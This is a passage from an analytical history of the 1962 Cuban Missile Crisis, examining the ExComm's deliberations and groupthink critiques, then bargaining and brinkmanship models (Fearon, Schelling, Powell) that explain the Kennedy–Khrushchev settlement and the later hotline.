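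McNamara suggested a blockade that evening, as a course between diplomacy and an attack, but it attracted little support at first. Over the next two days the air strike began to look worse. The Joint Chiefs argued that a small strike on the missiles alone would be a mistake, because Cuban and Soviet aircraft could hit back, so the list of targets kept growing. On 18 October George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor, and Robert Kennedy took up the comparison. Around midnight President Kennedy dictated a note for his own records, in which he said that opinion had moved during the day from an air strike to a blockade.

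On 20 October Kennedy came back early from a campaign trip and heard the case for each plan. He favoured the quarantine but did not rule out the strike. The next morning he questioned General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the Air Force's tactical aircraft and would have led the attack. Sweeney expected the strike to succeed but admitted that it would probably not destroy all the missiles. Taylor estimated that it would destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles. Kennedy then confirmed his choice of the quarantine.

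Kennedy had already heard the substance of Sweeney's admission on 16 October, when Taylor told him that a strike would never be 100 percent effective. He still leaned towards bombing that day. Five days later he gave the point much more weight, after his advisers had spent the week working out what a surviving missile might do and how Khrushchev might reply. So the delay seems to have improved his reasoning more than his information.

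Kennedy gave the same explanation in a television interview that December, saying that if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did." A president has an interest in calling his own decision prudent, but the recording of 16 October supports his account. Kennedy could wait only because Moscow did not know about the photographs and because newspapers that had pieced together much of the story agreed to hold it. A government that learned of a missile base from a public satellite picture would have far less time.

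The Pentagon already had plans for a blockade, an air strike and an invasion, and the Atlantic Fleet had started on 3 October to move ships into position for a possible blockade. The ExComm's debates therefore did not originate the blockade option, but they kept this less violent option under consideration until the group had examined the one it had first favored.

The ExComm's deliberations did not expose every weak estimate. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) found that the Air Force had overstated how quickly the Soviets could move the missiles. When civilian analysts re-examined the question in the second week, a small strike looked more promising than Kennedy had been led to believe. His caution on 21 October therefore rested partly on a mistake, though the mistake turned out to favour peace.

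### What the recordings did to the story

Janis published his study in 1972, when nobody outside the government could hear the tapes, so his account of the missile crisis had to depend heavily on Kennedy's own circle, including Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, later listened to the recordings and found the memoir misleading. By Stern's account, John Kennedy was consistently the most cautious man in the room, and Robert Kennedy, who presented himself as an early opponent of the air strike, was often among the most aggressive.

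On the first day Robert Kennedy wondered aloud whether the government could stage an incident to justify an attack, and he mentioned the *Maine*, the American battleship whose sinking in Havana harbour helped to start a war with Spain in 1898. According to notes taken on 19 October by Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, Robert Kennedy said that a sneak attack was not in the American tradition. But he also said that it would be better for later generations if the United States faced the Soviet threat and eliminated it now. He was therefore a useful critic of the surprise attack, but it is doubtful that he could judge impartially between the two plans.

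The recordings also have gaps. The teams met at the State Department, where Kennedy had no microphones, so the evidence for the most admired procedure of the week consists of Meeker's notes and the participants' memories. The published transcripts are not fully reliable either. In 2000 Stern described the 1997 edition as "Too Good to be True". According to History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, According to Harvard*, the editors published four versions, including that one, without marking their corrections.

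Stern's reading weakens the claim that the procedures worked because the critics were neutral. It does not cast doubt on the change of opinion between 16 and 21 October, which the tapes also record. But it raises the possibility that Kennedy's decision was mostly due to his own temperament. Dobbs thinks a different president might have brought about a different outcome.

### Do good procedures produce good outcomes?

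One case cannot settle this question, so Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, compared 19 crises that American presidents faced after the Second World War. They looked for seven symptoms of bad decision-making, such as failing to survey the options, failing to survey the objectives and ignoring the risks of the preferred choice. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American vital interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both counts.

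Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked Herek, Janis and Huth's treatment of the missile crisis, the best documented of their 19 cases, against newer evidence. He found that their sources were incomplete. This matters for the other 18 cases too, because the sources for most of those were probably thinner still. Welch also doubted their criteria for judging a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

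Hindsight also biases the evidence in ways that no rating system easily corrects. Participants tend to remember a searching debate if they won and the doubts they should have voiced if they lost, and the historians who read their memoirs already know the result. Beckner, in *Decision-Making during Crisis*, compared the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Vietnam under Kennedy and again found more groupthink where the decisions were poorer. But there are only three cases, and Janis built much of the theory on them.

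The Strategy Bridge, which defends Kennedy's methods, accepts that a government can get a good outcome by luck, without a good process. The sociologist Gibson, in *Telling, but Perhaps not Believing*, went further when he compared the missile crisis with President Obama's decisions on Afghanistan. He warned that if Afghanistan ended worse, people looking back would probably put too much of the blame on the quality of the deliberation and the wisdom of those involved. Process may still matter, but the peaceful ending of 1962 is weak evidence for the ExComm's procedures, and the changes of mind on the tapes are better evidence.

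### A danger that dropped out of the conversation

Gibson's main work on the crisis examines the ExComm's talk turn by turn. In an account of his research published by Penn, then his university, he said that if the meetings shaped Kennedy's view of his options, the decision depended partly on "the rules, procedures and vicissitude of talk in a group setting". To him, the most revealing danger was bombing missiles that were ready to fire.

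On 16 October McNamara told the group that any air strike had to come before the missiles became operational. After that, the Soviets might launch any that survived. This was a serious argument against a blockade, which would take time. If it failed to make Khrushchev remove the missiles, Kennedy would still have to choose between accepting them and bombing them, but by then they would be operational.

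Advisers raised this objection early in the week but, according to Gibson, gradually stopped talking about it. Some left it out when they described how a blockade might unfold, while others alluded to it only vaguely or held back. When somebody did mention it, the others let the remark pass or cut the speaker off. Gibson calls this suppression, and he argues that Kennedy could choose the blockade only because the group had stopped discussing its most dangerous possible consequence.

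In *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, an introduction to the transcript of 27 October, Welch and Blight (1987) note that the CIA reported on 19 October that two of the three R-12 sites were already operational. McNamara had argued that any air strike had to come before the sites were operational, so by his rule it was too late for one before Kennedy chose the quarantine. Yet a strike remained Kennedy's main alternative until the crisis ended.

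Gibson's finding is awkward for both Janis and his critics. By Janis's standards, a group deliberates badly if it stops discussing the worst drawback of its preferred plan. Yet deliberating badly in this way may have helped the ExComm reach the safer decision, because if it had kept discussing that drawback, it might well have gone back to the plan that avoided it, which was to bomb the missiles at once.

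A defender of the ExComm could reply that the advisers remembered the danger and decided to accept it. This reply has some force for Kennedy, who kept asking about the danger. Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled that the president's first question at each daily briefing was whether the warheads had arrived. The reply is weaker for the advisers as a group, because they stopped talking about the danger, and a group that has accepted a risk usually plans for it.

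### Kennedy against his advisers

By Saturday 27 October the quarantine had been in force for three days, and work on the missile sites was continuing. Khrushchev's second letter had just arrived, demanding that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Welch and Blight found that this demand dominated the afternoon's discussion, and that Kennedy was more willing than almost anyone else to accept it.

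Kennedy argued that most of the world would think it reasonable to trade the Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Jupiters were obsolete, and if the United States refused and a war spread to Europe, the allies would ask why it had not taken the offer. The day before, on 26 October, he had told the ExComm that he doubted the quarantine would be enough and that only an invasion or a trade would get the missiles out of Cuba.

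Most of Kennedy's advisers resisted trading the Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They expected other members of NATO, the Western military alliance, to conclude that Washington would sell out an ally to solve a problem in the Caribbean. They had some evidence for this. On 24 October Dean Rusk had asked the American missions in Paris and Ankara how the allies would take a trade, and the missions had warned him of grave consequences. On the 27th the Turkish government publicly rejected the idea. In a State Department paper, Raymond Garthoff granted that the Jupiters had little military value but pointed out that the same was true of Berlin. Both mattered as symbols of America's commitment to its allies.

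The same afternoon, the group heard the Joint Chiefs' proposal for an air strike and an invasion. The Chiefs wanted the strike by Monday unless there was irrefutable evidence by then that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. Everyone already knew what the Chiefs thought. The National Security Archive reports that when Taylor finished presenting the recommendation, Robert Kennedy said teasingly, "Well, I'm surprised!" The president did not take up the proposal.

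McNamara and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, later recalled that most of the group favoured military action by that day. Sorensen called the evening's discussion "rancorous", and Ball remembered being frightened that the men who wanted an air strike would wear the president down. The transcript that Welch and Blight studied does not support these recollections well. Dillon, McCone, Taylor and Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, spoke little. Nobody seems to have lost his temper, and few remarks showed any enthusiasm for a major attack. Compared with 16 October, the advisers talked less about nuclear war and more about diplomacy, and Kennedy controlled the discussion much more firmly.

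The recordings are probably a better guide than memories from 25 years later, but they are incomplete because some conversations took place elsewhere, and McGeorge Bundy, who transcribed the tape, had been one of the main speakers. Silence is also hard to interpret. Welch and Blight agree with Janis that the ExComm avoided groupthink, but they mention in a footnote that the hawks may have been its victims. Interviews suggest that Dillon, Nitze and Taylor either did not fully speak their minds to Kennedy or have misremembered what they thought. Vice President Lyndon Johnson was silent while Kennedy was in the room and talkative after Kennedy left.

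Thompson did change the president's mind. Kennedy expected Khrushchev to insist on the removal of the Jupiters, now that he had demanded it in public. Thompson, the only person present who knew the Soviet leaders well, thought Khrushchev might settle for a promise not to invade Cuba. Several others had already suggested answering the first letter and ignoring the second, but Welch and Blight find that Thompson's argument won over the reluctant president. This is a good example of how expert advice can help, because it gave Kennedy an option he had nearly given up on and would lose little by trying.

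Kennedy did not rely on the ExComm's deliberations alone. After failing to persuade the group to accept a trade, he sent his brother to the Soviet ambassador that evening with a private assurance about the Jupiter missiles. Only about half of his top advisers knew of the assurance, and Welch and Blight report that Taylor and Nitze were not told of the meeting. They suggest that avoiding groupthink in the Cabinet Room may not have mattered much by then, because the president was making the decisive choices elsewhere.

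On 27 October, then, Kennedy did better by leaving his advisers than he would have by following most of them. A defender of the ExComm can still say that Kennedy understood the drawbacks of the trade because his advisers had spent the day explaining them, and that this was why he kept the assurance secret. The secrecy had a drawback too. Bernstein, a Stanford historian, points out that nobody told Johnson about the deal, and wonders whether he would have negotiated more seriously over Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy's famous firmness included a concession. That is speculation, but it shows how a hidden compromise can mislead people who later try to learn from the crisis.

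### Questions the ExComm barely asked

In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Bernstein criticizes the quality of the ExComm's thinking. He finds its discussions "frequently desultory" and says the group never systematically examined why Khrushchev had sent the missiles.

Most members assumed that Khrushchev wanted leverage over Berlin. Rusk and McCone mentioned in passing that the Soviets were far behind in long-range weapons. Nobody suggested that Khrushchev might be defending Cuba, although some of those present knew about Operation Mongoose. Kennedy compared the deployment to putting American missiles in Turkey, apparently forgetting that the United States had already done so, and his advisers had to remind him.

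The intelligence estimate of 19 September, which the ExComm had in its files, correctly identified the Soviet motive. But it had also wrongly ruled out missiles, so once they turned up, the advisers had some reason to distrust its account of the motive too, though the inference was faulty.

Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that Janis was wrong to admire the ExComm because its members shared the false Berlin assumption throughout, when Khrushchev was in fact responding to the Jupiters and to covert operations against Cuba. The evidence on Khrushchev's motives mostly supports her about Berlin, but the assumption's effect on the decision is harder to judge. It made leaving the missiles in place seem likely to encourage further Soviet demands. It also made bombing them look more dangerous, since Khrushchev might answer by seizing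 West Berlin, which was a reasonable fear whatever his original motive.

Qureshi also argues that the White House punished dissent. On 20 October Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy to offer to give up the Jupiters and the base at Guantánamo, and several colleagues attacked him for it. That December a magazine article by two journalists, one of them a friend of Kennedy's, quoted an unnamed official as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler in 1938. The article came too late to silence anyone in October, and Kennedy had heard Stevenson out. He refused to give up Guantánamo but accepted that the Jupiters might have to go if the Soviets raised them. Still, Stevenson's proposal was close to the one Kennedy secretly adopted a week later, and an adviser who saw Stevenson attacked for it would have learned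 to keep such ideas to himself.

The ExComm considered secret diplomacy only briefly. Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy on 18 October to recommend approaching Khrushchev privately first. He argued that if this failed, Kennedy could still try other measures, whereas a public confrontation might lead straight to war. Bernstein finds it hard to explain why the group dismissed this so easily. Its members worried that Khrushchev would stall while his crews finished the sites, or would announce the missiles himself and seize the initiative. These were fair objections, but the ExComm did not assign a team to answer them, as it did with objections to the air strike and the blockade. Bohlen could not press his case in person because he left that day to become ambassador to France, and staying behind might have given the secret away.

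All the options the teams worked on were ways of getting the missiles out, and the ExComm never fully debated how much the missiles added to the military threat. On 16 October McNamara thought they posed mainly a domestic political problem, and Bernstein reports that Bundy and Kennedy agreed that they did not realistically increase the military threat. Other officials disagreed. On 25 October William Kaufmann, a Pentagon consultant, calculated that with the Cuban missiles in place a successful Soviet attack could destroy 20 percent of American nuclear weapons.

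Kennedy recognised that the aim came from his own public warning in September. "Last month I should have said we don't care," he told the ExComm on the first day. Having given the warning, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. According to *Thirteen Days*, he and his brother also agreed on 24 October that Congress would have impeached him if he had not acted. *Rationality at the Brink*, a 1978 article, offers a psychological explanation of how he dealt with the conflict between keeping his prestige and avoiding war. Leaders in a crisis want both, and when the two clash they tend to persuade themselves that one policy serves both. The article argues that Kennedy did this. His belief that firmness was also the safest course may have been correct, but it meant he did not have to ask how much risk of nuclear war his credibility was worth.

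In his note of 18 October, Kennedy recorded that one adviser, Bundy, had argued against any action because the Soviets would retaliate in Berlin, and had suggested simply taking note of the missiles. Everyone else thought this would make the American promise to defend Berlin less believable. By the next day Bundy was arguing for an air strike, and nobody else took up the case against acting.

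## Why would leaders who did not want war keep risking it, and what made them settle?

By the end of the first week Kennedy's advisers had stopped discussing whether to leave the missiles alone, and on 22 October he publicly demanded that Khrushchev remove them. Both men expected the harm from a nuclear war to far outweigh anything they could win in Cuba. They still spent six days testing each other, and the worst incidents of the crisis happened the day before they settled. Political scientists and economists have tried to explain how sensible leaders can take such risks.

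### Why a bargain should beat a war

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, started from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. In his example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player ($50 minus the $20 cost), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

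More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, and the war would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace to war if the deal gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. In the example, this range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Greater losses widen the range, and a nuclear war would cause such great losses that almost any settlement over Cuba should have fallen inside it.

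Fearon gives three reasons why leaders may still fail to reach the deal. They have private information, such as how long they would hold out, and a reason to misrepresent it, because the side that seems readier to fight gets better terms. They may be unable to trust each other's promises, since no higher authority punishes a government that breaks its word. Or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide, such as a throne. Fearon finds this last reason the least convincing, because governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really problems of trust. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots, but each would have to trust the other to keep his promise not to fight if he lost.

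Fearon argues that lack of information alone cannot explain a war. If both players in his example are certain of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. But they could compare what they know and discover that one of them is wrong, so we still need to explain why they don't.

In 1962 the reason was fairly plainly that each leader struggled to convince the other. Kennedy complained in the *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, that the Soviets had given him "the most explicit assurances", publicly and privately, that they were sending no offensive weapons. Because Khrushchev had lied about the missiles, he had trouble persuading Washington of things that were largely true, such as his fear for Cuba. Kennedy wrote in the *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, that his greatest concern had been that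 Moscow might misjudge American determination. He probably meant it, but the letter could not prove his resolve, because a bluffing president would have written the same thing.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A leader can try to prove his determination by threatening war, but a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, since carrying it out would destroy his own country. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) offered a way round this in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A leader cannot credibly threaten to jump off a cliff with his opponent, but he can make a credible threat by standing with him near the edge, where the ground is loose and either of them might slip.

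In *We haven't got but one more day*, the economists Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) argue that Kennedy was in effect telling Khrushchev that neither of them wanted war, that the quarantine risked one, and that Khrushchev could end the risk by withdrawing the missiles. The risk had to be large enough to make Khrushchev comply and small enough for Kennedy to bear, but Dixit and colleagues stress that neither man could set it precisely. The loss of control over submarines and spy planes described earlier therefore also gave the threat its force.

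Kennedy's behaviour fits this only partly. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that American officials knowingly used the risk of war to limit Soviet options. But in the second week Kennedy almost always chose the mildest course his advisers discussed. Powell sees no contradiction, because he thinks brinkmanship does not require boldness. A leader may hate each extra day of danger but hate backing down more.

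### Who gives way first

Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of nuclear attack it would run to get its way. Suppose Kennedy would accept a 10 percent risk and Khrushchev only 1 percent, and both know this. Khrushchev can see that he would be the one to back down and that waiting would only add danger, so he gives way at once or never starts the quarrel. The two sides don't need to know the exact figures, as long as both know whose resolve is greater.

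In Powell's model, crises happen when neither side is sure how much risk the other will accept. Each hopes the other will stop first, and the longer they wait, the greater the chance that events get out of control. Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. If one side would accept up to a 4 percent risk of disaster and the other up to 7 percent, the crisis ends when the risk reaches 4 percent. The second side wins, but both have run the same 4 percent risk.

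A leader need not go as far as his resolve would allow. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because at each step it weighs the chance that its rival is about to quit against the danger of waiting. Powell offers these numbers only as suggestions, and the pattern matters more than the figures. The danger is greatest when the two sides seem evenly matched, and it falls when either is clearly tougher.

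Dixit and colleagues turned the same idea into a game of thirteen steps, one for each day of the crisis. The chance of catastrophe rises every day, and neither leader knows how terrible the other would find it. Leaders who dread it most concede early, so each day without a concession gives both leaders more reason to think the other is tough. Neither can stop the risk from growing except by conceding. Uncertainty about the other side's resolve also helps explain why Khrushchev took the gamble. If he had known in May how far Kennedy would go, he would hardly have sent missiles he would have to take back. Dixit and colleagues think he may have judged Kennedy weak after the Bay of Pigs and their meeting in Vienna in 1961.

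Reducing misperception does not always make a crisis safer. Using an earlier model, Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that it could make a crisis less stable, and that the more resolute state sometimes lost. These models leave out military strength almost entirely. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, later added a trade-off between power and risk, which resembles Kennedy's choice between an air strike and a quarantine. The strike would have brought more force to bear on the missiles but would have been more dangerous.

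### How much risk is worth running

A short calculation shows where resolve comes from. Suppose that a leader who stands firm will either see his rival concede, an outcome he values at *W*, or end up in a war, which he values at *D*. The war comes with probability *r*. If he concedes himself, he gets *C*. Standing firm is worth, on average:

(1 − *r*)*W* + *rD*

This is better than conceding when it is greater than *C*. Rearranging gives the condition:

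*r* < (*W* − *C*) / (*W* − *D*)

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the highest chance of war at which standing firm is no worse than backing down. It equals Powell's measure of resolve, which he writes with the losses from submission and disaster as positive numbers. The table's values are invented. A concession by the rival counts as 0, because it only restores what the leader had before, and war counts as −1,000.

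| Value of conceding (*C*) | Critical risk | Best choice if the chance of war is 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 percent | Concede |
| −50 | 5 percent | Stand firm |
| −100 | 10 percent | Stand firm |

All three leaders know that the chance of war is 3 percent, and none of them has reasoned badly. They choose differently because they have different amounts to lose by giving way. A leader who values conceding at −100 will accept ten times as high a risk of war as one who values it at −10, and repeating the facts will not change his mind.

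Correcting a wrong estimate can make a leader either more or less willing to risk war, as in the earlier example of the invasion. The first leader will stand firm if he believes the chance of war is only half a percent, and the third will concede if he believes it is 15 percent, but each would do the opposite if he knew the true chance.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Standing firm has only two possible endings, the rival's surrender and war.
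- The leader knows *r*, which nobody in 1962 could calculate.
- All wars are equally bad, from a clash at sea to the destruction of both countries.
- The leader goes by the average result, and his values stay the same throughout the crisis.

*D* measures how bad the war would be in the leader's eyes, so deaths in other countries add to it only as far as he cares about them.

Kennedy and Khrushchev had both made conceding more painful for themselves. In September Kennedy had publicly warned against offensive missiles, and his speech of 22 October made a retreat even more humiliating. Khrushchev had tied his prestige to Cuba's survival. By the formula, these commitments made each man willing to run more risk. Anything that made a retreat less painful would lower the critical risk and make stopping more attractive, and the settlement did roughly that for both men.

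### What Khrushchev was prepared to accept

Dixit and colleagues, following the historians Fursenko and Naftali, write that the Soviet Presidium decided on 22 October, before Kennedy spoke on television, not to let the crisis lead to war. The decision was not absolute, because the Presidium twice prepared orders allowing the use of tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion, and cancelled them both times before sending them. By 25 October the leadership was willing to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, but it also agreed to "look around" for something better.

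Washington knew nothing of this. Khrushchev was defiant in public and in his letters, and on 24 October he accused Kennedy of having "thrown down the gauntlet" (*Khrushchev to John F. Kennedy*). The next day the State Department's intelligence bureau noted that Soviet ships were turning away from Cuba and only tankers still seemed to be on course. Its note, reprinted in the department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, was headed "Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay". The bureau had read Soviet actions fairly but missed what the Soviets would settle for.

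Khrushchev came closer to saying so on 26 October, in a long private letter to Kennedy (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). He still insisted that the weapons in Cuba were defensive, arguing that a cannon is defensive or offensive depending on how it is used. But if the United States promised not to attack Cuba and to restrain others from doing so, he wrote, "this would immediately change everything". He compared the crisis to a rope in which the two of them had tied "the knot of war", which would tighten as they pulled until even the man who had tied it could not undo it. The image fits Schelling's idea of a risk that both sides share and neither controls.

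The letter was less clear about what Khrushchev would give. He offered to send no more arms and said that the need for Soviet military specialists in Cuba "would disappear". He did not explicitly promise to remove the missiles, so McNamara had some reason to call the letter "full of holes".

The second letter, which Khrushchev made public on 27 October, was much more definite. In the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, he offered to remove the weapons that Kennedy considered offensive if the United States removed its "analogous means" from Turkey. Moscow would promise to respect Turkey's borders and leave the country alone, and Washington would promise the same for Cuba. Inspectors trusted by the Security Council would check the withdrawals on site, with the permission of Cuba and Turkey, and the two governments would finish within a month. Khrushchev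 added that Soviet officers controlled the weapons in Cuba, so that "any accidental use of them to the detriment of the United States is excluded". The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down Major Anderson's plane without orders from Moscow.

The Presidium had discussed and approved both of Khrushchev's letters, though members of the ExComm guessed that hard-liners had forced the second on him, or even that he had lost power. Dixit and colleagues think two things encouraged him to ask for more. The American navy was enforcing the quarantine gently, letting a tanker through without boarding it and only briefly inspecting a freighter, the *Marucla*. And the columnist Walter Lippmann, who had good contacts in Washington, had proposed in print trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Kennedy's caution at sea made a clash less likely, but it also gave Khrushchev a reason to demand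 more.

### The offers of Saturday night

Kennedy answered the first letter, as Thompson and others had advised. His reply, the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), attributed to Khrushchev a clearer offer than he had made. "As I read your letter," Kennedy wrote, the Soviet Union would remove the missiles under United Nations supervision and send no more, and the United States would then lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion. He did not mention Turkey. He wrote only that a settlement would allow the two sides to work on "other armaments", and warned that linking Cuba to wider questions of European security would make the crisis worse. The White House released the text to the press as it went to Moscow.

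Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the same evening. According to Dixit and colleagues, he set out three terms. The Soviets would withdraw their missiles and IL-28 bombers from Cuba, with verification. The United States would promise not to invade. The American missiles would leave Turkey a few months later, but the Soviets would lose this concession if they mentioned it in public or linked it to Cuba. Kennedy wanted an answer within 12 to 24 hours and warned of "drastic consequences" without one.

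Robert Kennedy (1969) described the meeting differently in *Thirteen Days*. He wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could be no trade under pressure, although his brother had long wanted the missiles out of Turkey and expected them to be gone soon after the crisis. He also denied giving an ultimatum. His account of the trade cannot be trusted. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted at the Moscow conference in 1989 that Kennedy's diaries had treated the missiles in Turkey as an explicit part of the deal, and that he had cut this from the book.

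The president had also prepared for a refusal. In 1987 Dean Rusk, the former secretary of state, disclosed that on that Saturday evening Kennedy had let him dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University. If Washington gave the signal, Cordier would pass the statement to U Thant, the acting secretary-general, who would propose a public exchange of the missiles in Turkey and Cuba as if the idea were his own. Kennedy could then have accepted a proposal from the United Nations instead of a demand from Khrushchev. He never gave the signal, and the story depends mostly on Rusk's memory 25 years later. It agrees, though, with what Kennedy said on tape throughout that afternoon.

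### Why the Jupiters had to stay secret

The United States already wanted to replace its obsolete Jupiter missiles in Turkey with a Polaris missile submarine in the Mediterranean. But the Turkish government treated the Jupiters as a matter of prestige, and Dixit and colleagues suggest that it may also have had a sound military reason to keep them, because missiles on Turkish soil tied the United States to Turkey's defence more firmly than a submarine that could leave at short notice. Kennedy's advisers had also warned him about the effect that removing the missiles would have on other allies.

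Kennedy also had to consider opinion at home, with congressional elections ten days away. Some of the senators he consulted wanted stronger action. William Fulbright, a Democrat, told him that a blockade seemed "the worst alternative". Dixit and colleagues doubt that Kennedy could have kept to a moderate course if the public and his advisers had turned decisively against it. A public trade would have let his opponents say that Khrushchev had smuggled missiles into Cuba and been rewarded for removing them.

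Secrecy reduced the political damage the concession would do to Kennedy, and so made possible a deal he might otherwise have refused. It also meant that Khrushchev could not publicly claim the concession he had won. When the Presidium dismissed him two years later, the Cuban adventure was one of the main charges against him.

Secrecy also made the promise harder to enforce. Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy returned a Soviet letter setting out the arrangement because he feared it might one day surface and damage him politically. Khrushchev therefore had no signed promise. But he knew a secret that would have embarrassed the Kennedys, and they had their own reason to remove the missiles, which were obsolete. The United States removed the last Jupiters from Turkey in April 1963.

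The pledge not to invade was not much firmer on paper. Kennedy had made it conditional on United Nations supervision, and Castro refused to admit inspectors. A later memorandum published by the State Department described the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down". Its writer added that the Soviets had removed their missiles and the United States had not invaded. Each government could see whether the other kept its word and respond if it did not, which may have mattered more than a signed treaty.

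### What changed between 22 and 28 October

By 25 October Khrushchev was privately willing to leave Cuba in exchange for a promise, and Kennedy had accepted on 20 October that the Jupiters might have to go. Some of the evidence about what each man would accept dates from 27 October.

| Possible settlement | Khrushchev | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| The missiles stay and the quarantine ends | He would have preferred this | He refused it |
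| A public exchange of missiles, with pledges | He demanded it on 27 October | He prepared a way to accept it, on Rusk's account |
| A pledge not to invade, with secret removal of the Jupiters | This was the final arrangement | He offered it on 27 October |
| A pledge not to invade, and nothing else | He was willing from 25 October | He offered it publicly on 27 October |
| The missiles leave and Cuba gets no pledge | There is no sign that he would have accepted | He demanded it on 22 October |

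The three settlements in the middle of the table were acceptable to both leaders. Kennedy had not yet offered a pledge on 25 October, so the table does not prove that the two men could have settled that day, but they were probably close. They then went through 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, largely because neither knew how much the other would concede.

New facts had little to do with the change. Khrushchev learned on 22 October that Kennedy had found the missiles, but no single discovery after that explains his decision on the 28th. Kennedy learned of the Luna launcher and the loss of Anderson's plane, but either could have pushed him towards an attack as easily as towards a deal.

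The timing counts against the idea that Khrushchev settled because he was offered more, though better terms seem a more likely explanation, especially since the secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles became known. Dixit and colleagues report, following the editors of the White House tapes, that he decided to back down before he received Dobrynin's message, which only reinforced his decision. If so, neither the secret promise nor the deadline that came with it made him give way. The terms he accepted were essentially the ones his colleagues had approved three days before. He may still have been glad of the extra concession, which could have mattered a good deal if the withdrawal had run into trouble.

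Khrushchev's estimate of Kennedy's resolve changed in both directions. On the 26th and 27th he thought there was time to get more, and asked for the Jupiters to be removed. By the 28th he no longer thought so. Air Force reserves had been called up the day before, and Kennedy's published letter had made Khrushchev's own proposal public, so refusing it would have been awkward.

Fear was probably as important. Khrushchev had learned that his officers had shot down an American plane without his permission. He also read Castro's letter of 26 October as a call for a first strike. *Document Friday* (2010), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, describes Castro as ready to sacrifice his country to nuclear war for the socialist cause. That is harsh, because Castro was writing only about what to do if the United States invaded, and he thought an air strike more likely. His letter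 reached Moscow at about the time Khrushchev was making up his mind, so its influence on the decision is uncertain. But it can only have added to Khrushchev's sense that other people might start the war without his approval.

In the formula, Khrushchev's estimate of *r* rose, while a public pledge made conceding less painful. Kennedy's position changed in a similar way. He stopped demanding that Khrushchev withdraw the missiles for nothing in return, and he chose not to retaliate for the downed plane because he feared where retaliation would lead.

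Waiting for a better deal was a large part of the danger, and it is hard to put in a single category. It passes the test for (a), missing facts, because Kennedy would have learned from a true report of the Presidium's decision of 25 October that a pledge was enough. But Khrushchev was hiding that decision for the same reason that a seller hides his lowest price. If Kennedy had known it, he might have kept the Jupiters and offered only the pledge, or pressed for still more. If Khrushchev had known of the plan with Cordier, he would have had good reason to hold out for a public trade. The facts were therefore missing because of (c), conflicting interests, and better analysts on either side could have uncovered them only by guessing well or by spying.

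### The hotline

Some of the delay came simply from slow communications. A Soviet messenger delivered Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 in the afternoon, when it was still morning in Washington. The embassy had to translate it and send it by telegram, and the whole text did not reach the White House until 9:15 that evening. Dobrynin later recalled that a Western Union messenger on a bicycle collected his urgent reports to Moscow. On 28 October Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his acceptance, and Kennedy answered through the Voice of America, because a public broadcast was faster than a private message.

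The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and the link opened that August. It was a teleprinter line rather than a telephone because written text gave each side time to translate and think. Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier was the backup.

A fast link might have made a difference on 26 October. If Kennedy had read Khrushchev's first letter that morning, he could have accepted its terms before the Presidium approved the second, and a public acceptance would have made it harder for Khrushchev to demand more. This is far from certain, because the ExComm would still have wanted to discuss the offer and McNamara would still have found gaps in it. But it is one of the few points in the crisis when communicating a few hours sooner could plausibly have spared both sides the events of 27 October.

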